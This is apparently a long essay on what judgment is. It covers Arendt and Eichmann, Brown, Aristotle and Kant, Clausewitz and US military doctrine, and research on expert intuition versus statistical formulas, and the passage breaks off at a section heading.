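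Arendt based this claim on what she had seen in her own generation, but it is too sweeping. Jehovah's Witnesses refused to serve in Hitler's army because they held to a commandment, and many died for it. Firm rules can therefore protect people as well as fail them. Her argument does show that a person who follows rules without thinking is safe only to the extent that the rules are.

Arendt also did not think that Eichmann merely obeyed. She argued that adults who "obey" a government are really supporting it, and she thought he deserved to hang. Berkowitz argues that the popular picture of a clerk following orders comes more from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who found that ordinary volunteers would give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to.

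The main objection to Arendt's reading of Eichmann comes from Bettina Stangneth, a German philosopher whose history *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* draws on papers from his years in hiding in Argentina. In 1957, during long recorded discussions there with a circle of Nazis, he said that he would have been satisfied if all 10.3 million Jews in a Nazi count had died. Stangneth argues that he spoke from "a complete system of thought", not thoughtlessly. In an interview published as Beckerman's *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*, she describes him as an engineer of the murders who later pretended to be a cog. Robin (2014), in *Dayenu in Reverse*, reports evidence from Stangneth and the historian Deborah Lipstadt that Eichmann took the initiative and sometimes defied directives. Another historian, Christopher Browning, thinks Arendt found an important concept but chose the wrong example of it. Stangneth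 also wants to keep the concept, and points out that Arendt was far from the only reporter Eichmann fooled at the trial.

Berkowitz replies that Arendt knew the worst of this material, since *Life* magazine had printed much of it in 1960. He concedes that she was probably wrong to doubt that Eichmann ever believed in Nazism. But an ideologue, in Arendt's sense, deduces everything from a single premise, and can do so rigorously without ever considering how things look to the victims. In Kant's terms, Eichmann reasoned consistently but ignored the second maxim.

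The reply saves part of her view, but if "thoughtless" describes both a clerk who never reflects and a fanatic with a worked-out theory, it explains less about either. Eichmann could present himself to the court as a harmless official, so he must have had some idea of how he looked to the judges. Perhaps he could take other people's standpoints when it suited him but did not care what he learned, in which case his failure was closer to what Aristotle meant by bad character. It is also risky to read too much of Arendt's later theory into the book. Crooked Timber's *The Arendt Wars Continue* (2014) notes that she worked out her Kantian ideas in earnest only around 1970. The philosopher David Luban adds that "the banality of evil" appears only once in the text, and that she explicitly declined to call it a theory.

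So Eichmann is a better example of how consistent reasoning can serve mass murder than of someone who follows rules without thinking.

### Brown: judgment as a trained skill

Harold Brown, an American philosopher, wanted an account of judgment that would suit science and everyday expertise. His book *Rationality* (1988) defines judgment as assessing the evidence and deciding reasonably without rules, which is the definition Siegel attacks. His *Judgment and Reason* (1994) revises the theory and compares judgment to physical skills.

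A physicist who understands exactly how a bicycle stays upright still has to practise before riding one. Students of logic also learn by practice. After enough exercises, they can tell which step in a proof is worth trying next, though no teacher has given them a rule for it. This comes more easily to some people than to others, and even experts sometimes fail, but their failures don't show that the skill is imaginary.

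Brown uses the word more narrowly than Kant. For Brown, an opinion is a judgment only if the person has expertise in the field and knows the details of the case. Someone who lacks either may hold a true belief, but only by luck. Habitual actions, such as washing the dishes or starting the car, do not involve judgment either, and trying to use it there would waste effort. If the car won't start, there is a need for judgment, but only people who know something about engines can exercise it.

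Brown used the neural networks of the time to explain how a brain could exercise judgment without following hidden rules. Engineers gave these networks no rules for the task and trained them by adjusting the connections slightly after each wrong answer. Brown took this as evidence that a physical system can learn to respond sensibly without instructions. His explanation does not limit this ability to human beings.

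Brown thinks good judgment alone does not make a belief rational. A person should also test the belief by observation, by formal methods such as logic and arithmetic, and by the criticism of competent peers. Peers matter because an individual lacks some information, misses alternatives and tends to be too fond of their own ideas. Descartes thought one mind could find the foundations of knowledge by itself, but he still sent his *Meditations* to other philosophers before publication and printed their objections with his replies.

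In 1988 Brown had gone further and claimed that a castaway such as Robinson Crusoe would still have judgment but would not be fully rational. He later withdrew this as an overstatement, since Crusoe has only lost one way of catching his mistakes. A person must put a judgment to their peers and take their criticism seriously, but may still rationally reject the majority view. No rule settles when this testing has gone on long enough, so someone has to decide, and that decision is another judgment.

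### What makes a judgment correct?

An account of judgment has to explain why one of the two soldiers who disagree about the crawling man can be wrong. If no rule settles which of them is right, they may seem to be reporting only their own reactions.

For Aristotle, the correct judgment is the one a person of practical wisdom would make. *Nicomachean Ethics Book VI*, a set of teaching notes, quotes his definition of virtue as a mean "determined by reasoning, such as a person of practical wisdom" would use. But we need a way to identify such a person, and identifying them by their correct judgments would be circular. Aristotle saw part of this difficulty, admitting that "act as the right rule dictates" is about as useful as telling a patient to take whatever a doctor would prescribe.

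Aristotle started from people widely credited with practical wisdom, such as the Athenian statesman Pericles. But in Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that Pericles made the Athenians lazy, cowardly and greedy. And because Aristotle thinks that bad character distorts a person's view of ends, each side in a dispute about ends can dismiss the other as corrupt. His answer works better where people already agree on what they are trying to achieve. An army, for example, can identify sergeants who have usually read situations correctly and ask what they would have seen in the crawling man.

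Kant thinks that someone who calls a flower beautiful claims that everyone should agree, while someone who likes its smell does not, because people's sense of smell differs. The claim to everyone's agreement can be legitimate, he argues, because all people share the mental powers that knowledge of any kind requires. If a response depends only on those powers, and not on emotion or private interest, it should hold for everybody. People test a judgment by comparing it with the possible judgments of others, which may differ from their actual ones. The main advantage of this test is that it allows a person to be right when everyone nearby is wrong, as Arendt's non-participants were.

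To apply Kant's test, the soldier would ask whether the man would still look dangerous to someone he had not been shooting at a minute ago. This removes a good deal of bias, but it cannot correct a mistake about the facts. If mud hides a grenade in the man's hand, an impartial observer will miss it too. Nobody else can check the comparison, because the soldier makes it in his imagination. Kant admits that people easily get this wrong, for instance by mistaking charm for beauty, and he never offered the test as a way to settle questions of right and wrong.

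Brown distinguishes whether a judgment is true, which depends on the world, from whether it is rational, which depends on how the person reached and tested it. Given what they knew, ancient astronomers were rational to reject Aristarchus's suggestion that the earth moves round the sun, even though they were wrong. So a soldier can judge rationally and still be wrong about the man, or judge badly and guess right.

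Siegel objects in *Rationality And Judgment* that this makes rationality too easy to achieve. If expertise and discussion with peers guarantee a rational result, then any conclusion can count as rational, including two opposite ones. It also becomes hard to explain why judgments must rest on reasons. The objection is strong against Brown's 1988 wording but weaker against the later version, in which observation can overturn what the experts agree on. Brown cites the case of N-rays, a kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot and his colleagues thought they had detected early in the twentieth century. They were competent and agreed with one another, but an American visitor, Robert Wood, showed that they were deceiving themselves.

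Brown's answer is the easiest of the three to put into practice, but it depends on having an outcome to observe. We can see whether a bridge stands, but if the soldier fires, nobody will ever see whether the man would have reached the rifle. Peers can still examine what the soldier saw and the reasons he gave, provided that somebody keeps a record, but they may share his unit's bad habits. Eichmann's colleagues, for example, would have been no use as critics of his work. Brown also admits that people under severe time pressure may be unable to decide rationally. Most testing of the soldier's judgment therefore has to happen in training or afterwards.

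Of the four accounts, Aristotle's comes closest to including all five parts of judgment. Kant and Arendt both want judgment to exclude a person's own interests, which leaves little room for intent.

| Part | Aristotle | Kant | Arendt | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Includes it, and ranks particular facts above general truths | Includes it in determining judgment; reflecting judgment has to find the concept | Requires no special learning | Includes it, as expertise and the details of the case |
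| Experience | Includes it, and says it takes years | Thinks practice sharpens a natural talent but cannot replace it | Values it when people do not force it into old categories | Includes it, as training and practice |
| Reflection | Includes it, as slow deliberation | Explains it as comparison with others' possible judgments | Includes it, as inner dialogue and taking other standpoints | Includes it, as testing by observation, logic and peers |
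| Intent | Includes it; good character must set the goal | Leaves private interest out of judgments of beauty | Leaves it out; self-interest narrows judgment | Explains it as the aim of reaching true beliefs |
| Instinct | Explains it as trained perception, and separates it from lucky guessing | Explains it as natural talent, and in matters of beauty as feeling | Leaves it out; automatic reactions replace judgment | Includes trained responses but leaves out mere habit |

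## How do military thinkers and armed forces define judgment?

Military writers start with decisions under severe time pressure, where Brown's account no longer works. Commanders often have to make these decisions with poor information while an enemy tries to mislead them. The most influential account of how they do this is in *On War*, by the Prussian general Clausewitz, which his widow published after he died in 1831.

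### Clausewitz on what theory is for

Military writers before Clausewitz looked for the rules of victory in things they could calculate. Some thought the whole secret of war was bringing superior numbers to the right place at the right time. Others built a system on feeding the troops. One reduced an army's situation to the angle it formed with its base, which Clausewitz dismisses as useless geometry. He objects that these writers look for fixed quantities when everything in war is uncertain. He also objects that they consider only material things, although fear and courage affect every fight, and that they study one side's actions, although the enemy reacts to each of them.

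The point about reaction goes further than Aristotle's complaint that laws are too general, because an opponent in war creates unusual cases on purpose, whereas a law court meets them by chance. A theory can deal only with types of case, so commanders must rely on judgment and talent to work out how a particular enemy will respond to a particular move.

Clausewitz concludes that nobody can write a theory of war that supports a commander on all sides. He still thinks theory is useful for analysing the means and ends of war and testing that analysis against military history, so that each officer does not have to work everything out anew. Theory should educate a future leader's mind "but not accompany him to the field of battle", just as a sensible tutor does not guide a pupil by the hand for life.

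Clausewitz thinks commanders must have absorbed their knowledge before the battle, because the situation keeps changing and may demand a decision at any moment. An architect, by contrast, can look up a formula for how strong a pier must be, apply it almost mechanically and get the right answer without having discovered the rule or fully understood it. Clausewitz adds that great commanders seem to find war easy because their knowledge has become part of them, so people put their success down to natural talent when much of it came from study and observation.

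Clausewitz thinks rules work better in tactics than in strategy, and that judgment meets far fewer difficulties in the lower ranks, where an officer has fewer aims to consider and can see most of the facts. The soldier watching the wounded man crawl towards a rifle is a counterexample, since he can see everything and still cannot tell whether the man is helpless. But Clausewitz was writing about how to win, more than thirty years before the first Geneva Convention, and did not have to ask whom the law protected.

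### Coup d'oeil and determination

Clausewitz estimates that three-quarters of the facts on which action in war depends are uncertain. Reports also arrive piecemeal, so new information often makes a commander less certain. Clausewitz argues that commanders therefore need the intellect to keep some glimmer of the truth and the courage to follow it.

Clausewitz calls the intellectual quality *coup d'oeil*, French for "glance". The phrase originally meant judging distance and time by eye, a skill that mattered most when cavalry was the main arm and had to move fast. He extends it to the mind's eye and defines it as the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long study. In the five-part list, it is closest to trained instinct.

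But Clausewitz defines coup d'oeil by its success. A commander who quickly "sees" something false does not have it, though the experience may feel exactly the same at the time. Clausewitz partly answers this by looking at average results. He says an ordinary mind may hit on the truth once by accident, but its lack of understanding will show over many cases. This is sensible and resembles Davis's point about the records of chess players and weather forecasters, but few generals fight enough battles to build up such a record.

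The courage to act on the glimpse is determination, which older translations call "resolution". It is courage in the face of responsibility rather than physical danger. Clausewitz notes that some very clever people lack it, and that some people who see clearly and do not fear responsibility still cannot make up their minds. He traces determination to a habit of mind in which the fear of hesitating overcomes every other fear. Determination requires doubt, so a bold officer who never noticed any reason to hesitate is not showing it. Many officers have it in a junior post and lose it on promotion, when they see the consequences of a mistake more clearly and their surroundings are unfamiliar.

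Coup d'oeil gives a commander judgment, and determination turns that judgment into a decision. None of the five parts covers determination. That seems right if judgment is only the ability to assess a situation, since a hesitant general may still understand the battle. But it is a serious gap if the list is meant to describe someone an army could trust with a command.

### Can officers gain experience from the past?

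If commanders need experience to develop this kind of insight, they will struggle to develop it in peacetime. The American historian Sumida argues in *The Clausewitz Problem* (2009) that addressing this difficulty was one of the main purposes of *On War*. Inexperienced Prussian leaders had lost catastrophically to Napoleon in 1806, and after the wars Clausewitz feared that another inexperienced generation would have to face France. On this reading, the book is meant more to teach people how to exercise supreme command than to describe what war is.

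According to Sumida, Clausewitz wanted officers to re-enact the decisions of past commanders in their own minds. They had to be real decisions, because an invented case might rest on unrealistic conditions. But the historical record leaves out much of what made a decision hard, such as the commander's fears or the reports that turned out to be wrong. The officer therefore fills the gaps with guesses, and theory guides the guesses by indicating what usually weighs on a commander. Sumida writes the method as two equations:

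Verifiable historical fact + theory-based historical surmise = synthetic experience

Synthetic experience + reflection on it = improved capacity for judgment

Suppose an officer studies General Matthew Ridgway's takeover of the American Eighth Army in Korea in December 1950. The officer first learns that Chinese forces had driven the army south of the 38th parallel, that its commander had died in a jeep accident, and that Ridgway got the news by telephone in Virginia. Ridgway wrote in his memoirs that he planned to visit every commander in the field and look for firmness in their faces before choosing whether to hold or attack. The officer then has to imagine the rest, including how far Ridgway could trust reports from a retreating army and what the other options looked like before anyone knew that the Chinese offensive would stall. Finally, the officer reflects on what made the choice difficult.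 Sumida contrasts this with the US Army's courses, which he says mostly asked whether past decisions had been right or wrong.

This reading is controversial. McCranor, in *On the Pedagogical Intent of Clausewitz's On War*, calls it novel and notes that Sumida supports it by comparing Clausewitz with twentieth-century thinkers, although there is evidence that a contemporary, the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, influenced him. Clausewitz's chapter on theory supports part of the reading, since he expects the study of military history to turn knowledge into skill. A weakness of the method is that it gives officers little feedback, because they learn how Ridgway's choice turned out but never how their own alternative would have.

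### What the manuals offer as a definition

American officers read *On War* at every stage of their education. They also read doctrine, the official written guidance on how an army fights, which often uses the word "judgment". In 2017 Walker and Bonnot counted it 29 times in the US Army's leadership manual and 31 times in its manual on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how. They complained that the Army did little to explain judgment. The contents list of the leadership manual, *ADRP 6-22*, includes a section headed "Sound Judgment", so they wanted an explanation of how judgment works.

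Walker and Bonnot say the "informed opinion" comes from intuitive and deliberate thinking together. Intuition usually supplies an answer first, and deliberate thinking checks it, often with little effort, until something surprising prompts more careful thought. When both kinds of thinking fail, Walker and Bonnot write, an informed opinion turns into "uninformed conjecture". The lieutenant who passed the dirty sprayer knew almost nothing about field sanitation, so by that standard the lieutenant had not made a judgment, yet the article presents the case as a judgment that failed. "Informed" therefore seems to describe good judgments rather than all judgments.

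The US Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) describes four levels of meaning, from data through information and knowledge to understanding. Staff process raw data into information and analyse information into knowledge. Commanders and staffs then apply judgment to the knowledge to reach understanding, which means grasping how the parts of the situation relate well enough to act. For instance, a sensor's count of vehicles on a road is data, and an analyst may conclude that a tank battalion is moving west. Commanders and staffs use judgment to decide whether the battalion is attacking or retreating.

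The manual explains clearly where judgment comes in, but not what it is. In one place it bases judgment on experience, expertise and intuition. A few pages later it says that commanders acquire judgment through experience, training and study, and that its basis includes knowledge of the science of war and a strong ethical sense. It also says that intuitive decision-making draws on "knowledge, judgment, experience" and several other qualities, which makes judgment and intuition each part of the basis of the other. People may well develop the two together, but these circular descriptions don't define either one.

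The US Army's companion manual on leadership, *ADP 6-22* (2019), comes closer to a definition by stating that judgment requires the capacity to assess situations accurately, draw rational conclusions and make decisions. Walker and Bonnot wanted to keep that last element, making decisions, separate from judgment. A summary table in the same chapter changes "rational" to "sound, ethical" and adds making reliable guesses. The chapter opens its discussion with General Omar Bradley's remark that judgment comes from experience and experience from bad judgments, but adds that experience helps only people who learn from it.

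| Source | What judgment is | Does it include the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Clausewitz (coup d'oeil) | Rapid discovery of a truth that others miss | No; determination carries it into action |
| Walker and Bonnot | An informed opinion, formed by intuitive and deliberate thinking | No |
| *Mission Command* | What turns knowledge into understanding | No; commanders use it to make decisions |
| *ADP 6-22* | A capacity to assess, conclude and decide | Yes |

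The US Marine Corps, by contrast, puts its main statement about judgment at the front of its manuals, as an instruction to the reader. *Warfighting*, its official account of how Marines fight, contains no techniques or procedures, only broad guidance that "requires judgment in application". The Marine Corps uses the same words about its manual on command and control, and leaves detailed procedures to other publications. Its planning doctrine, as summarised in the Marine Corps Association's *The MCDPs*, assigns analysis to the science of war and judgment to the art. Walker and Bonnot would not accept that division, since deliberate analysis is half of what they mean by judgment.

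### A century of argument over the estimate

The two services' disagreement reflects a long-running argument in armies over how much of a commander's thinking should follow a procedure. It has centred on the "estimate of the situation", the step in which a commander or staff weighs the circumstances and works out what to do. The estimate has been part of US Army operation orders since 1909. Wheaton and Morningstar, in War Room, trace a struggle ever since between people who wanted to sharpen the commander's intuition and people who wanted a more scientific process run by the staff.

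Just before the Second World War, the Army's operations manual favored the commander's side. It called for rapid thinking, warned that a leader who delayed in an emergency for lack of information showed a lack of energy, and told commanders not to change a decision without a compelling reason. Wheaton and Morningstar point out that these instructions work together only if there is a single decision to make. When the next uncertain report arrives, the commander is supposed both to act on it and to stick to the earlier plan.

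By 1960, doctrine gave the staff the larger role. It called for separate estimates from the personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and civil affairs officers, among others, and the factors to consider ranged from hydrography to sociology and vulnerability to nuclear attack. The 2008 operations manual, written after hard experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, gave the commander a larger role again. Staffs would keep "running estimates" up to date, and the commander would use them to form a picture of the situation and accept risks. The 2017 edition did not discuss estimates.

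Wheaton and Morningstar cite psychological research on both sides. They reject the extreme conclusion that a gifted amateur with the right thinking skills would do better than a veteran commander. They also want doctrine to stop treating intuition and deliberation as opposites.

The 2019 edition of *Mission Command* advises commanders to combine analytic and intuitive decision-making. In analytic decision-making, they compare several options against criteria and pick the best, which is thorough but slow. In intuitive decision-making, they recognise the kind of situation and settle for an acceptable option. They should not rely on intuition alone, though in an emergency the analysis may last only a moment. This is reasonable advice, but the wording leaves unclear whether judgment means intuition or analysis. One paragraph recommends "experienced judgment over deliberate analysis" to keep up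 the pace of operations, which equates judgment with intuition. Elsewhere in the chapter, staff officers apply judgment to information as part of their ordinary work. An officer who reads that the commander must exercise judgment could reasonably conclude that the commander should either trust their instincts or study the staff's analysis.

### Written guidance that leaves room to depart from it

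Every army needs doctrine so that units that have never met can work together. Armies also know that doctrine will not fit every situation, so they expect officers to notice when it does not apply. In 1905 the US Army wrote in its field regulations that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". The German army had gone further in 1888 by codifying *Auftragstaktik*, a style of command in which officers had to respond to the situation as they saw it, even if that meant violating earlier directives. Officers' separate decisions stay coordinated mainly because they share an understanding of the commander's intent, the purpose behind the order.

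The US Army still gives the same warning as the Marines. Stenson (2025), in *Army publishes doctrinal primer on the profession of arms*, reports that General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, introduced a new manual on what it means to be a soldier by saying that it "requires judgment in application".

A further rule about when to set doctrine aside would not remove the need for judgment, because applying that rule would also take judgment (Kant's regress). Clausewitz's practical answer was to use the book before the battle, to train the mind of the person who would later have to act without it.

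*Mission Command* gives its most detailed example of judgment in the story of a commander who set aside a standard practice. In June 1966, near Dak To in Vietnam, an estimated battalion of North Vietnamese troops surrounded Captain William Carpenter's company and was about to overrun it. The only aircraft available carried napalm. Carpenter reportedly called for a strike "right on top of us". He later explained privately that he had told the air controller to aim at the smoke marking his company's position. He knew a strike at the normal safe distance would not stop the attack, and he reasoned the napalm would splash forward and hit more of the enemy than of his own men. It did, and the company survived.

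The Army calls this judgment based on experience, and most of it was explicit reasoning from knowledge of how napalm behaves. Carpenter's choice was also defensible before anyone knew the result, because the likely alternative was losing the company. But the Army has an incentive to pick cases that ended well for its manuals. If the napalm had landed a little short, the Army might have used the same reasoning as an example of recklessness. When Ramos's platoon fired at the wrong place in Afghanistan, Ramos too was acting on several reports that agreed. An army that wants officers to depart from written guidance therefore has to judge them on what they knew at the time. *Mission Command* says commanders should tolerate mistakes, but also that they are responsible for everything their units do.

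Some officers think the Army's everyday regulations undermine the judgment its doctrine calls for. Cavanaugh, an Army strategist writing in 2014, gave the example of a rule that cadets must wear a reflective belt when running. A cadet who wears it at midday loses a chance to decide for themselves. On a dark, foggy morning the belt may not be enough, but the rule encourages the cadet to think it is. Cavanaugh cites the scholar Don Snider's view that judgment is the core of military expertise, and fears that such rules produce officers who always look to their superiors for guidance.

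Cavanaugh was replying to another writer, Andy Rohrer, who thought the belt showed only an aversion to risk. Rohrer has a point, because the belt rule is easy to follow and probably prevents some accidents. And if judgment is specific to a field, as Davis thinks, choosing what to wear on a run is poor practice for commanding a company. Cavanaugh's worry is more convincing where a regulation takes over decisions that officers will later have to make in combat, such as how much risk to accept.

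### Training judgment on purpose

In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jerry Hall, a retired US Army officer who now works as a wargaming consultant, describes judgment as a cycle of perception, attention, reflection and decision under pressure. More information doesn't remove the need for judgment, since someone still has to work out which reports matter before the opportunity passes. Hall argues that military training teaches procedures well but mostly leaves judgment to chance.

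Hall thinks an exercise develops judgment only if it meets three conditions:

1. The participants face a real trade-off between competing priorities.
2. They have some freedom to choose, within limits.
3. Their decisions have meaningful consequences.

Many exercises fail these conditions because they teach participants to complete a process. A tactical decision game is an inexpensive way to meet them. The instructor describes a situation, withholds some facts and gives the players a few minutes to decide. The players must defend their choice, then go through the situation again with one or two facts changed. There is no single right answer. Hall wants armies to start with the most junior leaders and to combine these games with longer wargames and with after-action reviews, in which participants discuss what happened and why.

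This differs from Sumida's version of Clausewitz, which requires real cases. A game can be unrealistic, as Clausewitz feared, but it puts players under time pressure and shows them the results of their own choices, which studying history cannot do. An instructor could get some of the benefits of each by basing games on historical battles. The third condition is the hardest to meet, since nobody dies in a wargame. *Mission Command* suggests something in between: during field training, a commander lets a subordinate carry out an excessively risky plan, with safety in mind, and then reviews it with them.

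Hall cites a 2004 Army Research Institute study of a training programme called Think Like a Commander as evidence that practice works. In the study, repeated tactical exercises improved officers' adaptive thinking and decision skills under time pressure. That counts against the idea that judgment is purely a gift, although the study does not show how much of the improvement would carry over to combat.

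If officers develop judgment through practice, they may lose some of it when they leave that practice to software. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make this argument about coup d'oeil in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They worry that commanders who habitually accept a system's recommendations will stop developing the ability to see when it is wrong, and that armies using similar systems will share the same blind spots. They want academies to make officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions, train them to challenge the machine's advice, and keep them able to work without it. They infer that the ability will decay from how people acquire it. An army could test this by having officers trained with such systems and officers trained without them command an exercise with the software switched off, then comparing how the two groups perform.

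## When do knowledge, experience and instinct make judgment reliable?

Officers who rely on software can lose skill, and how much that matters depends on how often trained judgment is right. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1950s. Some observed fire officers and nurses acting well on hunches they could not explain. Others compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas nearly always did as well or better. The two groups studied different kinds of task, which explains most of the disagreement.

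### Three things people call instinct

People use the word "instinct" for at least three different things. War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, by Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, treats them as kinds of intuition. Evolutionary intuition is inborn and expert intuition is trained, and both are already in the five-part list. Metaphysical intuition is a claimed special insight, usually spiritual, that gives humans access to truths they could not reach through evidence.

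People flinch at a sudden bang without having to learn to, and this is usually useful. But quick impressions of this kind suit the conditions in which people evolved. Hill and Gerras cite the observation that they also lead people to think that the earth is flat and that attractive people are more intelligent than others. An inborn response may be a fair warning of nearby danger, but it is a poor guide to anything complicated.

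Hill and Gerras reject special insight as untestable, since no result would persuade a believer to give it up. They are right about the explanation, but an observer can still test people who claim special insight by counting how many of their predictions come true. If someone's record is good, trained recognition is a more likely cause than special insight. Most of the evidence that instinct can be accurate is about trained recognition.

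### How experience becomes recognition

Michael Polanyi made "tacit knowledge" the usual name for knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they keep their balance. Most people can also recognize a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how.

Polanyi explains this by how attention works. People rely on some things to attend to others. A cyclist relies on the tilt of the frame while attending to the road, and a reader relies on the letters while attending to the sentence. People can describe what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on. If they turn their full attention to something they were relying on, it loses the meaning it had, as when a reader stares at a single letter and loses the sense of the line.

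That explains why experts often give thin accounts of what they do, but a better account may still be possible. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe research on nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a set of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers wrote a training programme for new staff.

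So some knowledge is tacit only because no one has yet asked about it in the right way. But writing it down does not remove the need for skill. A new nurse with the list still has to recognise each sign in a particular baby, a step that Kant and Ryle thought no rule could supply.

The best-known account of how learners reach that point comes from two brothers at Berkeley, Stuart Dreyfus, who worked in operations research, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher. Their 1980 report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, divides learning into five stages. At each stage after the first, one of four mental habits changes.

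| Stage | What the person goes by | How they see the situation | How they choose | Where their attention is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules that ignore context | Piece by piece | By working it out | Partly on their own performance |
| Competence | Features learned from real situations | Piece by piece | By working it out | Partly on their own performance |
| Proficiency | Features learned from real situations | As a whole | By working it out | Partly on their own performance |
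| Expertise | Features learned from real situations | As a whole | Intuitively | Partly on their own performance |
| Mastery | Features learned from real situations | As a whole | Intuitively | Wholly on the task |

Driving illustrates the sequence. A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor named. A competent driver also listens for the engine straining. A proficient driver sees at once that a wet bend is dangerous, but still has to work out whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert slows down without working it out, and a master at their best stops monitoring their own driving. The brothers later revised the stages. Kunst's *Skill acquisition and definition* lists the version most people now learn: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert.

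The model fits Ryle's view that rules are mainly for beginners. Its weakness is that it describes how people decide at each stage but not how well they decide. A share trader could progress through all five stages, from following textbook rules to trading effortlessly by instinct, and still do no better than chance.

### What fire officers do

In the mid-1980s the US Army paid for a study of how people decide when they have almost no time. The textbook method was to list the options, score each one and choose the best. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, doubted that a fire officer could do this in seconds. They guessed that officers would compare only two options, which they considered a radical idea.

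The researchers interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years in firefighting. Each interview lasted about two hours and concerned a difficult or unusual fire or rescue. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then built a timeline and, for each point where the officer could have acted differently, asked what the officer had known and what else had come to mind. The interviews covered 32 incidents with 156 such points.

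The guess was too cautious. In 127 of the 156 cases, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do without considering any alternative. Officers compared options in only 18 cases and had to invent a response in the other 11. They made 132 of the decisions in under a minute, and many said they had not made a decision at all. Hardly any were copying one particular earlier fire, because they had seen so many that the separate memories had merged into types, such as the ordinary house fire.

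From these interviews Klein and colleagues built what they call the recognition-primed decision model. Put as a sequence, it works like this:

1. **Cues.** The officer notices things such as the colour of the smoke, where the flames are and how the building is constructed.
2. **Recognition.** The cues match a familiar type of situation. With the match come a goal, a typical response and expectations about what should happen next.
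3. **Mental simulation.** If anything looks unusual, the officer imagines carrying out the response in this particular place. A snag may lead the officer to adjust it, or to drop it and imagine the next most typical response.
4. **Action.** The officer gives the order and watches whether the expectations come true. If they don't, the officer has to reconsider what kind of situation this is.

One rescue shows the third step. A lieutenant found a semi-conscious woman draped face down over the metal supports of a highway sign, below the overpass she had fallen from. The standard harness fastens at the front, so he imagined turning her over to put it on, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the idea. A second standard strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belts that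 firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckle easily from behind. He considered these options one at a time, in less than a minute.

The belt was the wrong choice. It was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and when the lieutenant imagined the rescue, he didn't account for how thin the woman was. She slid through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Taking the first option that seems workable is fast, but a better one may never come to mind.

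The most famous case in this research is about an officer who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor fell in. Walker and Bonnot retell it from a later book by Klein, in which a lieutenant is fighting a simple kitchen fire. The 1988 report has an earlier, messier version, in which a captain led his men into a house and sprayed the flames he could see in a back room. The flames kept coming back because the fire was in the basement. The room was unusually hot and quiet. The captain had no idea what was wrong, but he told everyone to leave. On the way out, the crew thought one man was missing, because they didn't know the captain had sent him outside to rest. The captain stayed behind and went to the window to ask about him, then jumped out when the floor of the next room collapsed.

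The captain put his decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that the cue was a mismatch between this fire and the way he expected heat, noise and water to go together after years of house fires. When questioned, he could partly explain this himself, saying that things cool down when you cool them "and this didn't". He could tell from experience that this was not the fire he thought he was fighting, but he could not tell where the real fire was.

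This explains the story well, but the captain told it ten years after the event and knew how it had ended. The whole study relies on officers' memories of incidents chosen because they were striking, and the researchers didn't formally test whether two people would classify the answers the same way. They did look for deliberate comparison first, and officers firmly denied it even when prompted, which makes the main finding more believable. The more important limit is that the researchers studied how officers decided and did not score how often they were right, so the study shows that experienced people rely on recognition but can't show that recognition is accurate.

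### Formulas that do as well or better

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, at forecasting matters such as academic success and the risk of violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians concentrated on the individual and neglected how common each outcome was.

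*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is now the comparison researchers cite most often, and it found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. In Kahneman and Klein's summary of the results, the formula was superior in 63 of 136 studies, about equal to the clinicians in 65, and worse in only 8. Most of the studies came from clinical psychology and medicine, and the researchers left out predictions of non-human outcomes such as the weather. A formula that only equals a clinician is still cheaper to use, but equal accuracy is not evidence that the clinician knows nothing.

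People's inconsistency explains part of the gap. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg took the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. From each clinician's answers he built a formula that weighted the test's 11 scales the way that clinician seemed to weight them. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It contained nothing the clinician didn't know, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

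Experts also disagree with one another, often by more than anyone in the organisation suspects. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. One of their examples is a 2015 study, described in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, in which 48 underwriters at a large insurance company each priced the same set of cases. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), explains that disagreement was measured by picking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, the result is 55 per cent.

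*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that this was also the median result at the company. When asked how much variation they expected between experts, 828 senior executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10 per cent. Two prices that far apart can't both be right, whatever the correct premium is. The average of many scattered prices might still be close to correct, so Kahneman went too far when he concluded that the underwriters were wasting their time, but a customer gets a price from only one underwriter.

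### The two conditions

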